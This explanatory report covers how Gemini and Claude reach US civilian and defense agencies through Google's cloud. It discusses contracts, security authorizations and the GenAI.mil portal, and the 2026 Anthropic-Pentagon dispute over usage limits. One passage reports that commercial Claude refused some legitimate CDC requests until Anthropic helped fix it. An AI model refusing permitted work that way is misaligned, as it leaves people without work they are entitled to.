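# Google Public Sector and frontier AI models in US government and defense clouds

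## How Google sells cloud and AI to the US government

Google Public Sector is the Google subsidiary that sells the company's cloud computing, office software and artificial intelligence to public bodies in the United States, from city governments to the Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025). Through it, officials can use frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The two relevant model families are Gemini, which Google makes, and Claude, which Anthropic makes and Google's cloud also offers. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over who may limit what the military does with a model once it has bought access. Much of that dispute depends on who holds the contract, who approved the software, and whose computers run it.

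### The company

Google announced its subsidiary Google Public Sector in June 2022. Its chief executive is Karen Dahut. In *Google Public Sector announces Board of Directors*, Dahut (2023) listed its customers as federal, state and local governments and education institutions. The largest early deal she listed was with the US Army, which planned to move 250,000 active-duty enlisted members onto Google Workspace, the company's email and document suite. The post, published eleven months after the founding, also introduced a board of directors separate from Google's own. Dahut was still chief executive in December 2025, when ExecutiveGov's *Navy Awards JWCC Task Orders to Google, Oracle for Cloud Capabilities* quoted her on a new Navy order.

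Google Public Sector sells products that other parts of Google build. Google Cloud runs the data centers and Vertex AI, the service customers use to access AI models. Google renamed Vertex AI to Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in 2026. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, develops Gemini.

An official who wants to use a model on Google's cloud needs three separate permissions. The agency needs a contract through which it can pay. The cloud service needs a security authorization for the kind of data involved. The agency must also issue an authority to operate, a senior official's signed decision to accept the risk of using that service for a particular purpose. Different people grant each permission, and a supplier can hold one for years without the others.

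### The contract

The Defense Department's main cloud contract followed a failed attempt in the late 2010s to buy from a single supplier under the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure program (JEDI), which Axelrod valued at $10 billion in *Alphabet, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon to Build Pentagon Cloud*. Microsoft won the contract, and Amazon went to court. According to Copp and O'Brien (2022) in *Pentagon splits $9 billion cloud computer network contract between 4 firms*, Amazon questioned whether the first Trump administration had steered the award to Microsoft out of hostility to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive. The Pentagon's inspector general found no evidence of improper influence, but could not establish how far the White House had been involved because the White House restricted access to witnesses. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021, saying that technology had changed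 during the delays.

The replacement was the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC). In December 2022, the Pentagon awarded JWCC contracts to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. According to Lopez (2022), in *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability*, John Sherman, then the department's chief information officer, stressed two advantages: the contract covers unclassified, secret and top secret work, and the department deals directly with the cloud companies, without a reseller.

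Reports of the award usually gave its value as $9 billion, which was the maximum for all orders to all four suppliers combined. *Solicitation/Contract/Order for Commercial Items* (Washington Headquarters Services, 2022), which is Amazon's copy of the agreement, awarded under the same solicitation as Google's, sets this shared maximum. A Pentagon spokeswoman confirmed it to Gomes and Stone (2022) in *Pentagon splits $9 billion cloud contract among Google, Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft*. The Pentagon's notice for Google, reproduced in AFCEA's *Google Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Contract*, can give the impression that each company had its own $9 billion, because it describes a contract "with a ceiling of $9,000,000,000" and doesn't mention sharing. According to the same notice, the award obligated no funds. Each supplier was guaranteed only a single order of at least $100,000.

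The ordering period has a three-year base, which ended on December 7, 2025, and two one-year options. If the Pentagon exercises the second option, it will run from December 8, 2026 to December 7, 2027. The award notice gives an estimated completion date of June 8, 2028, six months after that option would end, which is why press reports say the contracts run to 2028. Orders already in progress can outlast the ordering period by up to a year, and in some cases slightly longer.

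Winning a place on JWCC only entitles a company to compete for orders. A military office describes what it needs, and procurement rules give the four suppliers a "fair opportunity" to bid unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the contract, said it had placed more than 200 orders by mid-2026 and took 45 business days on average to award one, according to AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud*. The office pays fixed unit prices for what it uses, and the supplier must stop work before the bill exceeds the order's funding limit.

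It is less clear how much real competition there is for each order. In September 2025 the Army placed an order with Google Public Sector, which SAM Daily lists as *JWCC Google Cloud Platform IL 2-6 ECMA* (2025). HigherGov's contract-data entry for the order, *W519TC25FA214*, shows one bid, and with Google's product already named in the title, there was little real competition. The Navy called its December 2025 orders competitive, but *Department of the Navy Awards Cloud Computing Task Orders* (Gamboa and Nguyen, 2025) describes one for Google's platform and another for Oracle's. The services may often decide which clouds they want before they ask for bids, though two examples are weak evidence for this.

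Estimates of spending vary widely, mostly because they count different things. Perez's *DISA Reports Growth in JWCC Cloud Orders* (late 2025) reports that DISA officials put total orders at more than $3.9 billion as of the last fiscal year, some of which the department may never spend. The government had obligated, or legally committed, far less by September 2026, about $1 billion, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026). Amazon had $564 million of that and Microsoft had $291 million. Google and Oracle together had the remaining 17%, or about $175 million.

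The Pentagon has not published a separate figure for Google's share. Fierce Network's *Pentagon's JWCC task orders top half a billion dollars* reported that, early in the program, a spokesman declined to say how many orders each company had won. The best substitute is HigherGov's *HC105023D0002*, a record of Google's JWCC contract as of December 2025. It lists two figures for obligated money, $35.9 million and $42.3 million, and a potential value of $84.1 million for all of Google's orders. If the potential value is comparable with DISA's $3.9 billion, Google had about 2% of the business.

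These records can conflict, and public databases generally leave out classified contracts. The Army's notice values its September 2025 order at $46.8 million, while HigherGov lists the same order at up to $3.7 million, perhaps because only one figure includes later years. Still, Google would need a great deal of unrecorded business to be more than a small supplier under JWCC.

Google will have to compete again for a place on JWCC's successor. In September 2026 DISA requested bids for that contract, JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace Core, which is worth up to $21.6 billion over as long as ten years. Offers are due on October 6. *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ* (Edwards, 2026) describes a competition open to any US-based "hyperscale" provider, meaning a company that runs cloud data centers on the largest scale, with AI among the program's objectives. A companion contract,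 Premier, is to cover smaller cloud companies and software sellers, with awards expected in the third quarter of 2027. DISA's *2025 Forecast To Industry* (2025) projected an award to the large providers between April and June 2027, but the request for bids came out about a quarter later than that forecast assumed, so the award may slip too.

JWCC serves Defense Department buyers. Civilian agencies need other contracts, such as the General Services Administration agreement covering Gemini for Government, Google's AI package for federal agencies.

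If a supplier wants its usage policy, the list of things customers may not do with a model, to bind the military under the JWCC contract, the natural place for it is license text that the Pentagon has agreed to. Officers who place individual orders cannot change the main contract, and its terms prevail wherever an order conflicts with them. Suppliers sell from a catalog, and a service can be added quickly only if it has a security authorization, costs no more than it does commercially, and has license terms identical, paragraph by paragraph, to terms the Pentagon has already accepted. Adding a service with new terms requires a formal request to the contracting officer in charge of JWCC. The government can also have any item removed from the catalog at its discretion. These provisions come from Amazon's copy of the contract, and the license documents attached to Google's may differ.

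### The security authorization

For civilian agencies, the relevant approval comes from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which the General Services Administration (GSA) runs. It is meant to let many agencies rely on one security review of a cloud service. FedRAMP High, its strictest baseline, covers unclassified data whose exposure or loss could do severe harm. FedScoop's *Google earns FedRAMP High authorization for more than 100 additional commercial services* lists health care, law enforcement, finance and emergency response as typical fields.

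An independent assessor, usually paid by the cloud company, tests the service against more than 400 security controls at the High level. The assessor reads the company's security plan, interviews staff, scans for known flaws and attempts to break in. The assessor typically checks who can log in, how the service encrypts data, whether an intruder would show up in the logs, and how quickly the company repairs flaws and reports incidents. The assessor does not check whether a model's answers are true or judge what an official may ask the model to do.

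The Defense Department adds its own scale of impact levels (IL) for cloud data. DISA grants a provisional authorization at each level. The examples below are typical but not official.

| Level | Kind of data | Example | Who approves the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP High | Highly sensitive unclassified data | Patient records at a federal hospital | GSA |
| IL2 | Unclassified, with no special controls | Text for a public recruiting website | Defense Department, which accepts a FedRAMP Moderate or High approval |
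| IL4 | Controlled unclassified | A soldier's personnel file | DISA |
| IL5 | More sensitive controlled unclassified data, and unclassified national security systems | Maintenance data for a weapons system | DISA |
| IL6 | Secret | A war plan marked secret | DISA |

The scale has no levels 1 or 3 because the department merged them into neighboring levels. Top secret data is outside the scale and needs separate approval. People often mistake IL5 for a classified level. Axelrod, reporting that Google had received IL5 approval in the week of the JWCC award, described the data as classified, but the contract puts IL5 on the same order line as IL2 and IL4, under unclassified work. Secret data starts at IL6. Most JWCC work is at IL5 or IL6, according to DISA's program manager.

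DISA's authorization is provisional in that each agency still decides for itself whether to use the service. The agency's authorizing official reviews the evidence, how the agency would set up the service, and who would have access, then grants or refuses the authority to operate. Two offices can reasonably reach different decisions about the same approved service. For example, a medical command might refuse a feature that a logistics office accepts.

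Approval also covers much less than all of Google's cloud. Google Cloud publishes a list of individual services and their status at FedRAMP High, IL2, IL4 and IL5. Many entries in the April 2026 version have exclusions. The entry for BigQuery, a database for analyzing large amounts of data, excludes two related products, and the entry for Gemini Enterprise, a search and assistant product, excludes NotebookLM Enterprise, a research tool. Generative AI on Vertex AI has its own entry, while Vertex AI Tuning, which lets customers adapt a model with their own examples, was still pending DISA approval. An agency can therefore have approved and unapproved services in the same account, and its administrators have to keep users away from the unapproved ones.

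Only Google's US regions are suitable for FedRAMP High and for IL2 through IL5. Its data centers abroad can support FedRAMP Moderate at most. The list covers services and features but doesn't separate model versions, so it is a poor guide to which version of Gemini is available to officials.

### Where the model runs

The simplest arrangement is to run the model in Google's ordinary US regions, on the same commercial cloud that companies use. Some competitors have built separate government clouds, but Google chose to separate customers' data by encryption instead of physically. Leigh Palmer, a vice president at Google Public Sector, defended this choice to FedScoop on grounds of scale and cost. She argued that AI needs a great deal of computing power and that a commercial cloud has more of it. She also said that with physically separate clouds it is "difficult to keep parity across the environments,"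 meaning that the government copy tends to fall behind. Palmer was selling the product, but her argument about parity seems sound. The drawback is that the customer has to trust encryption and access rules instead of a physical barrier.

Top secret work requires more than that. Google Distributed Cloud runs Google's software on hardware that can be installed in a government or contractor building, and its air-gapped version has no connection to the internet or to Google's own network. In 2024 Google announced that defense and intelligence agencies could use the air-gapped version for top secret data. ExecutiveBiz reports that the Navy's December 2025 orders also included air-gapped options for use at the "edge," meaning ships, remote bases and other places far from a data center. Google cannot reach a model on such a system remotely. Palmer's point about parity applies even more strongly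 here, because new versions have to be brought in by hand or through a controlled transfer.

A model can also run inside a partner's already approved environment. A contractor, such as the data-analysis company Palantir, holds the government contract and the security authorization, and adds the model to a platform its customers already use. Anthropic's Claude was first used for secret defense work this way, on Amazon's cloud. The model's maker avoids years of approvals, but there is now another company between it and the military user, so its usage policy binds that user only if the partner's contract includes it.

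## Which models reach which government users through Google

Through Google, Gemini is available for more sensitive government work than Claude is. Civilian agencies can use either model for sensitive unclassified records. For controlled military data, Google has approval for Gemini but not for Claude. Claude has been used for secret work on Amazon's cloud. The table shows the situation in early December 2026 and includes Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's counterpart to Vertex AI, for comparison.

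| Route | FedRAMP High | IL5 | Secret or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini on Google's cloud | Yes, since March 2025 | Yes, on GenAI.mil since December 2025 | Agreement signed April 2026; officials still described a rollout as planned in September |
| Claude on Vertex AI | Yes, since April 2025 | No | No |
| Claude for Government, on Palantir's platform | Yes | No | In pilot |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Yes | Yes | Yes, with Claude Gov models |

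A "yes" means only that the security approval exists. In March 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the department exclude a supplier on security grounds. The designation still in force covers any use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts, on any cloud.

### Gemini in civilian agencies

In March 2025, Google announced FedRAMP High authorization for its generative AI in two steps, a few days apart. The first covered the Gemini app and the Gemini features in Google Workspace. The second, announced on March 20 in *Vertex AI Search and Generative AI on Vertex AI achieve FedRAMP High* (Gupta and Rison, 2025), covered the service that agencies use to build their own software on Gemini and a search product that finds answers in an agency's documents and websites.

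They gave two examples of early use. The State Department's Bureau of Consular Affairs had put a Gemini chatbot on its travel website, and the National Archives was using Gemini to improve searches of part of its records. Neither is a demanding test of FedRAMP High, since travel advice is public and the Archives ran redaction tools alongside the model.

The larger offer came on August 21, 2025, through OneGov, a GSA program that negotiates one set of terms for the whole government. *Introducing 'Gemini for Government'* (Dahut, 2025) described a package of Gemini models, search across an agency's own data, image and video generation, and the research tool NotebookLM Enterprise. The package also included ready-made agents, which are programs that carry out a task in several steps, and let employees build their own.

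Google sold this package as having FedRAMP High security features, but some parts, including NotebookLM Enterprise, lacked FedRAMP High authorization. Google Cloud lists others in its deployment guidance for the package. An agency that switched everything on could have gone beyond what GSA had approved.

The price was $0.47 per agency for a year, whether the agency had a hundred employees or a hundred thousand. It therefore doesn't reflect what Gemini costs to run, and the number of agencies that signed up would be a poor measure of how much people use it.

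Nothing has replaced that price yet. In September 2026, Google and GSA extended the deal to November 15, and they later extended it again to February 28, 2027. GSA posted the second extension two days after the deal had expired, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026). Google declined to comment on the extension. Agencies also keep a 20% discount on Google's own cloud services.

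Google's competitors have already moved to charging by use, and Google may well do the same in March. That could be unpleasant for agencies that have built Gemini into their daily work at almost no cost. GSA credits OneGov with nearly $1.7 billion in savings, $1.4 billion of it from AI tools. If GSA measures savings against list prices, much of that figure may reflect how low the introductory prices were.

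On October 20, 2026, Google added Gemini for government services, a separate product with a confusingly similar name. It is a set of agents and connectors for particular administrative jobs, such as interpreting policy, checking procurement rules, taking in documents and translating official text into plain language. Will (2026), in *Google launches Gemini for government services as new ‘agentic solution’*, reported that it was in preview for federal, state and local bodies, and that the Department of Health and Human Services was already using it. Google promised in its press release that the product "will meet" the highest security standards. An agency should therefore check the product's own authorization before giving it sensitive records, because the approval for Gemini on Vertex AI may not carry over.

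### GenAI.mil

Gemini's largest known group of government users is in the Defense Department. On December 9, 2025, the department launched GenAI.mil, a portal where its staff can use commercial AI models. Gemini for Government was the first product on it, according to *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), an announcement by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO).

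Officials said at the time that Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would follow. ChatGPT and Grok arrived on August 31, 2026, so Google was the portal's only commercial model provider for almost nine months. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that all three models on the portal were cleared for IL5, and that the dispute with Anthropic had derailed the plan to add Claude.

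Most of the use appears to be for office work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave as examples writing a job description and drafting an annual report to Congress. He estimated that Gemini could cut the staff time for the report from 200 hours to five, but offered no measurements. In DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), Michael described the users as average employees, as distinct from "the warfighters in Central Command."

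The department has also begun moving older tools onto the portal. In June 2026, CDAO (2026) announced that it would move GAMECHANGER, its search tool for defense policy, to GenAI.mil, and that the data would go into Gemini Enterprise first.

The Pentagon updates the models on its AI portal from time to time. On April 27, 2026, it announced that it had added Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash (Salcedo, 2026, *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*).

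The 1.5 million users reported for the Pentagon's AI portal in June 2026 are almost certainly a running total of everyone who had ever used it. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reported them as daily users. The figure came from Michael, who did describe 1.5 million people as "using AI every day."

Michael's 1.5 million fits between the official counts of total users from before and after his remark. War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* announced more than one million unique users two months after the launch. DefenseScoop (2026) reported more than 1.2 million "discrete users" in April. Two weeks after Michael spoke, CDAO put the number who "have used" the portal at over 1.6 million. If his number were a daily figure, nearly everyone who had ever tried GenAI.mil would have been using it every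 day.

In September, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, gave a better, though still rough, estimate of daily use. He said that 1.7 million people had used the portal and that about half a million were using generative AI "pretty much every day," according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. That is about one in six of the department's three million personnel.

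Constantin treated the starting figure of 80,000 as the number of people on GenAI.mil at its launch. Mazol used it for staff who were already using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office, on tools built by the Air Force Research Laboratory and others. So the rise from 80,000 to 1.5 million compares users of older tools with everyone who had ever tried the new portal.

*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published within two days after Mazol's remarks, attributes that figure to a top defense official. It conflicts with Mazol's total, because the portal cannot have had more users in one week than it had ever had. Mazol may have been using an old total, since *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) had reported nearly the same number at the start of July. Or the weekly figure may count something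 other than individual people. Either way, totals since August 31 include people who use only ChatGPT or Grok, so they no longer measure Gemini's reach.

### Gemini on secret and top secret systems

GenAI.mil is cleared to IL5, which does not cover secret data. For classified work, Google has an air-gapped cloud, and it announced in 2025 that Gemini could run there. It signed an agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026 for classified use of its models.

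Even with an agreement and a suitable product, analysts can't use Gemini until someone installs the hardware, brings in the model and approves their particular system. In September, five months after the agreement, Mazol told the same conference that the department was "going to proliferate frontier models" to its secret network, its top secret network and its special access programs, which are more restricted still. He was describing a plan, and he didn't name the suppliers. Some offices may have had Gemini on a classified system by then, but he can't have thought the general rollout was finished.

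Computing capacity is probably one reason for the delay. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said at the September conference, "We don't have the capacity." An unclassified Gemini service can use the data centers that Google runs for all its customers. Michael told DefenseScoop that secret and top secret work needs a "bespoke" air-gapped cloud that only the government can use, so the department has to pay for dedicated machines. It has requested close to $30 billion for fiscal year 2027 for AI supercomputers and related infrastructure.

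### Claude on Google's cloud

Claude reached government users on Vertex AI soon after Gemini did. On April 2, 2025, Anthropic announced in *Claude on Google Cloud’s Vertex AI* (2025) that its models were authorized there for FedRAMP High and IL2. The IL2 authorization added little because FedRAMP High approval already suffices at that level. To use Claude, an agency sets up Assured Workloads, Google's controls for regulated data, then selects the model from the Vertex AI catalog.

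Anthropic described the approval as groundwork for IL5, but more than a year and a half later, IL5 authorization has not followed. As of November 2026, the table in *Claude for government* lists Claude on Vertex AI as included for FedRAMP High and "not included" for both IL5 and classified work. A line higher on the page advertises Claude on "AWS and Google Cloud with authorizations up to FedRAMP High and IL6," which could mislead a hurried reader because the IL6 authorization belongs to Amazon.

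The government authorizes cloud services, and a model is a component of a service, so the same model can have a different status on each cloud. Amazon has obtained approval for Claude at IL4 and IL5 in its separate government cloud. It also offers Claude in its secret and top secret regions, where national security customers use the Claude Gov versions. Claude's other path into secret defense work was Palantir's platform, which also ran on Amazon's cloud. Google's IL5 approval for Gemini doesn't extend to Claude.

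Palantir's FedStart platform, which hosts other companies' software inside Palantir's own approved environment, also provides a route for unclassified work. In *Google Public Sector and Palantir collaborate to bring Google Cloud to FedStart*, Palmer (2025) announced in April 2025 that FedStart would run on Google Cloud and that Anthropic would be the first company to use it there. Agencies would get the finished Claude application, so they would not need to build their own software as they would on Vertex AI. Palmer described it as "available soon."

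Anthropic now sells that kind of application as Claude for Government, a desktop program for chat and coding that runs on FedStart with FedRAMP High authorization. It has no web or mobile version. New models usually arrive shortly after their commercial release. Anthropic doesn't say which cloud hosts the product, so the 2025 announcement isn't proof that it runs on Google's today.

The Pentagon dispute reduced access to Claude less on Google's cloud than elsewhere. Before the designation, the military could use Claude on Vertex AI only for data that needed no special controls. In March 2026, Google said that Claude would stay available on its cloud for work unrelated to defense, and Anthropic was still telling customers the same in November. The designation doesn't apply to civilian agencies or to state and local governments, and it still lets defense contractors use Claude outside their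 covered defense work.

Civilian agencies therefore had three FedRAMP High routes to Claude in late 2026: Vertex AI, Amazon Bedrock and Claude for Government. Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's ordinary business product, and direct access to Anthropic's servers had no FedRAMP authorization.

GSA also made a new OneGov agreement with Anthropic on October 27, despite the litigation. It replaced a $1 introductory offer with a 40% discount on tokens, the pieces of text that suppliers count to measure use, and has no minimum purchase. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports a warning from Gartner analysts that token-based pricing makes costs hard to predict, because suppliers don't explain clearly how they count and bill tokens. Anthropic sells Claude for Government as prepaid usage with a fixed cap, which prevents a surprise bill, but an agency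 that reaches the cap has to buy more or stop using it.

### Two analysts, four requests

Suppose a civilian analyst at a federal health agency wants help summarizing patient complaints, which are sensitive but unclassified, and a military analyst wants help summarizing reports marked secret. Both ask to use Gemini and Claude through Google.

The civilian analyst can use Gemini if her agency's authorizing official approves the use and its administrators switch off features outside the FedRAMP High authorization. The agency can buy the $0.47 package until the end of February or pay for Gemini on Vertex AI.

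She can also use Claude through Vertex AI with Assured Workloads, and the Pentagon's designation does not prevent this. Google would bill the agency for tokens at Google's own prices, so the agency should ask whether GSA's 40% discount applies.

Whether the military analyst can use Gemini for secret work depends on his command. He can't paste a secret report into GenAI.mil, but he can use an air-gapped Google system if his command has one with Gemini installed and approved for secret data. Otherwise he has to wait for the rollout that Mazol described. Outsiders can't reliably count the commands that already have such a system.

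A Pentagon user who works with secret data cannot get Claude through Google. The Pentagon's designation bars Claude from the department's contracts, and Claude on Vertex AI is not authorized for secret data. If the Pentagon lifted the designation, the user could request Claude on Amazon's secret cloud, but Google would still have no approved way to provide it.

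## Who should decide how the military uses a model

The designation that keeps Claude out of Pentagon work resulted from a contract negotiation. The Defense Department wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding. Pentagon officials say they want to do neither, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Google and OpenAI also say they oppose both. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who writes the limits and who interprets them when a case is unclear.

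### The Pentagon: no veto for a vendor

The Pentagon holds that elected leaders and the officials who answer to them decide how the military fights, within the law, and that a software supplier can't add rules of its own. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned this position into purchasing policy in the department's AI strategy of January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by July 8, and wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications."

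Much of the strategy is about speed. Hegseth wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release. He argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," where a model does not reliably do what people intend. A separate list of forbidden uses for each supplier would slow the military down, because a planner who switched from one company's model to another's would have to check whether the task was still allowed.

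The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, has defended this view and filed a brief supporting the government in one of Anthropic's lawsuits. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, O'Neill (2026) argued that a company cannot sell into the defense market, present its technology as indispensable to the country's future, and then decide when the country may use it to defend itself. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, her colleague Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but objected to one becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations."

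Thayer's version is stronger because it doesn't depend on Anthropic being disloyal. If a supplier can withhold or alter a model, or attach conditions to it, commanders face a risk even when the supplier means well. The Pentagon's Emil Michael gave an example in a court declaration. He said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time for permission for an exception to one of its limits. In the middle of an attack, that call could take too long. The US District Court for the Northern District of California weighed his declaration in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the usage limits.

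Much depends on what counts as "lawful." The Pentagon's position is that Congress should close any gap in the law, since voters can remove legislators but not the head of an AI company. That is a good answer in principle, but in practice the department's own lawyers decide first what is lawful, and secret operations rarely come before a judge. Congress was also far from passing rules on military AI in the spring of 2026, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*.

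### Google: supply the government under stated principles

Google once promised stricter limits on military use than Anthropic was asking for in 2026. Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, as saying that the terms of DeepMind's 2014 sale to Google ruled out any military or intelligence use of its technology.

In 2018, Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to find objects in drone video. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Google then published AI principles that ruled out weapons and any surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms." It let the Maven contract expire in March 2019, and Palantir took over the work.

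Google removed both prohibitions from its principles in February 2025. Hassabis, who co-wrote the announcement, cited a global competition for leadership in AI. He later said that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted. He also insisted that the principles hadn't really changed, because Google had always required the benefits of a project to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. It is hard to agree with him, because employees could no longer point to a list of things Google would not build and had to trust its judgment in each case.

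On April 27, 2026, Google amended its contract with the Pentagon to allow classified use of its models. Neither side has published the text. The table compares the reported terms with what is known of OpenAI's agreement, signed two months earlier.

| Subject | Google's reported terms | Support for the report | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "Any lawful government purpose" | A Pentagon official confirmed the "lawful use" language | All lawful use |
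| Surveillance and autonomous weapons | The model "should not be used for" either without appropriate human oversight and control | Unnamed source; Google states a similar view publicly | OpenAI says the contract bars mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions |
| Control over operations | Google has no right to veto lawful decisions | Unnamed source | Unclear |
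| Safety settings and filters | Google helps adjust them at the government's request | Unnamed source | OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" |

The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* notes that The Information, a technology news outlet, relied on one anonymous source for the wording. The Pentagon official spoke to the Washington Examiner afterwards. Google confirmed the amendment in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) and said it would provide API access, which lets the customer's own software send requests to a model. Turner publicly criticized the veto and filter terms while he still worked at DeepMind, but his later account quotes the press report, so he probably isn't a second source for them.

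If the report is accurate, the words "should not" do not legally bind the Pentagon, according to legal experts who spoke to Nolan (2026) for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. The sentence can also be read as permitting domestic mass surveillance under proper oversight. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought OpenAI's contract did seem to guarantee against some kinds of mass surveillance, but he warned that OpenAI had released only part of it and that other clauses could weaken the guarantee.

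Contract papers released since then don't settle the comparison. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages through a lawsuit (*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026). OpenAI's amendment of February 27 has a section called "System Oversight," which the government blacked out completely. Google's papers have no such section, but this means little because the Pentagon had not yet released Google's agreement for classified networks.

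The filter term is easier to defend than it sounds, because a public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases and the military has good reasons to ask about explosives. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. But Google's reported terms let the government request changes to the filters for any lawful purpose, and Bullock reads them as requiring Google to make those changes.

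Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, answered the staff protest in a memo on April 28. *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* quotes him as writing that engagement with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies." *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that he didn't directly confirm that the contract existed. The typical work listed in Google's public statement was work few people would object to, namely logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defense of critical infrastructure.

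Google can also still turn down particular projects. In February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, although its entry had been among the successful ones. It officially cited a lack of resources, but internal records seen by Bloomberg showed that it withdrew after an ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. That suggests a workable division in which Google declines to build weapons but supplies a general tool to a lawful government. However, the same tool can help choose targets, and Google's ethics reviewers can't assess uses they haven't been told about.

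### Anthropic: two limits in the contract

Anthropic was willing to do military work, and defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The usage policy that the Pentagon's partners accepted was looser than the commercial one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it had always contained the two limits. Neither side disputes the court's account of what happened next, except where noted.

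In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. From December until early March, Michael and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. On autonomous warfare, he argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for it and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Better models could make the reliability argument out of date. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address," and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

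Legal experts told Nolan that the government can legally buy personal data from commercial brokers and have AI analyze it. AI could combine location records, purchases and social media posts that reveal little separately into a detailed picture of someone's life, and could do this for millions of people at once. A contract that permits every lawful use would permit this kind of analysis.

Amodei also denied wanting a veto. He wrote on January 15 that the proposed limits reflected what Anthropic knew about its own models and were "not second-guessing" the department's expertise in running operations. Anthropic said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. It is fair to distinguish a condition that both sides accept before a sale from a power to interfere afterwards. Michael's story about the phone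 call, if accurate, weakens that distinction somewhat, because a limit starts to work like a veto when only the supplier can grant exceptions.

On February 24, Amodei met Hegseth. According to Anthropic's description of the meeting, which the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable," but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply what national security requires. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to the military and the second as essential to it.

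Amodei refused publicly on February 26, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide that kind of access. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even those unrelated to defense. OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks the same day.

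The formal letter, dated March 3, was narrower. It excluded Anthropic from supplying the department's national security systems. Anthropic received the letter on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The federal judge in California set this designation aside in August, but a related case before an appeals court in Washington was still undecided.

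### Employees and outside critics: refuse what nobody can check

On the day Google signed its agreement, more than 600 of its employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, sent a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work. They argued that this was the only way to keep Google from being associated with serious harm, because harmful uses could otherwise happen "without our knowledge or the power to stop them."

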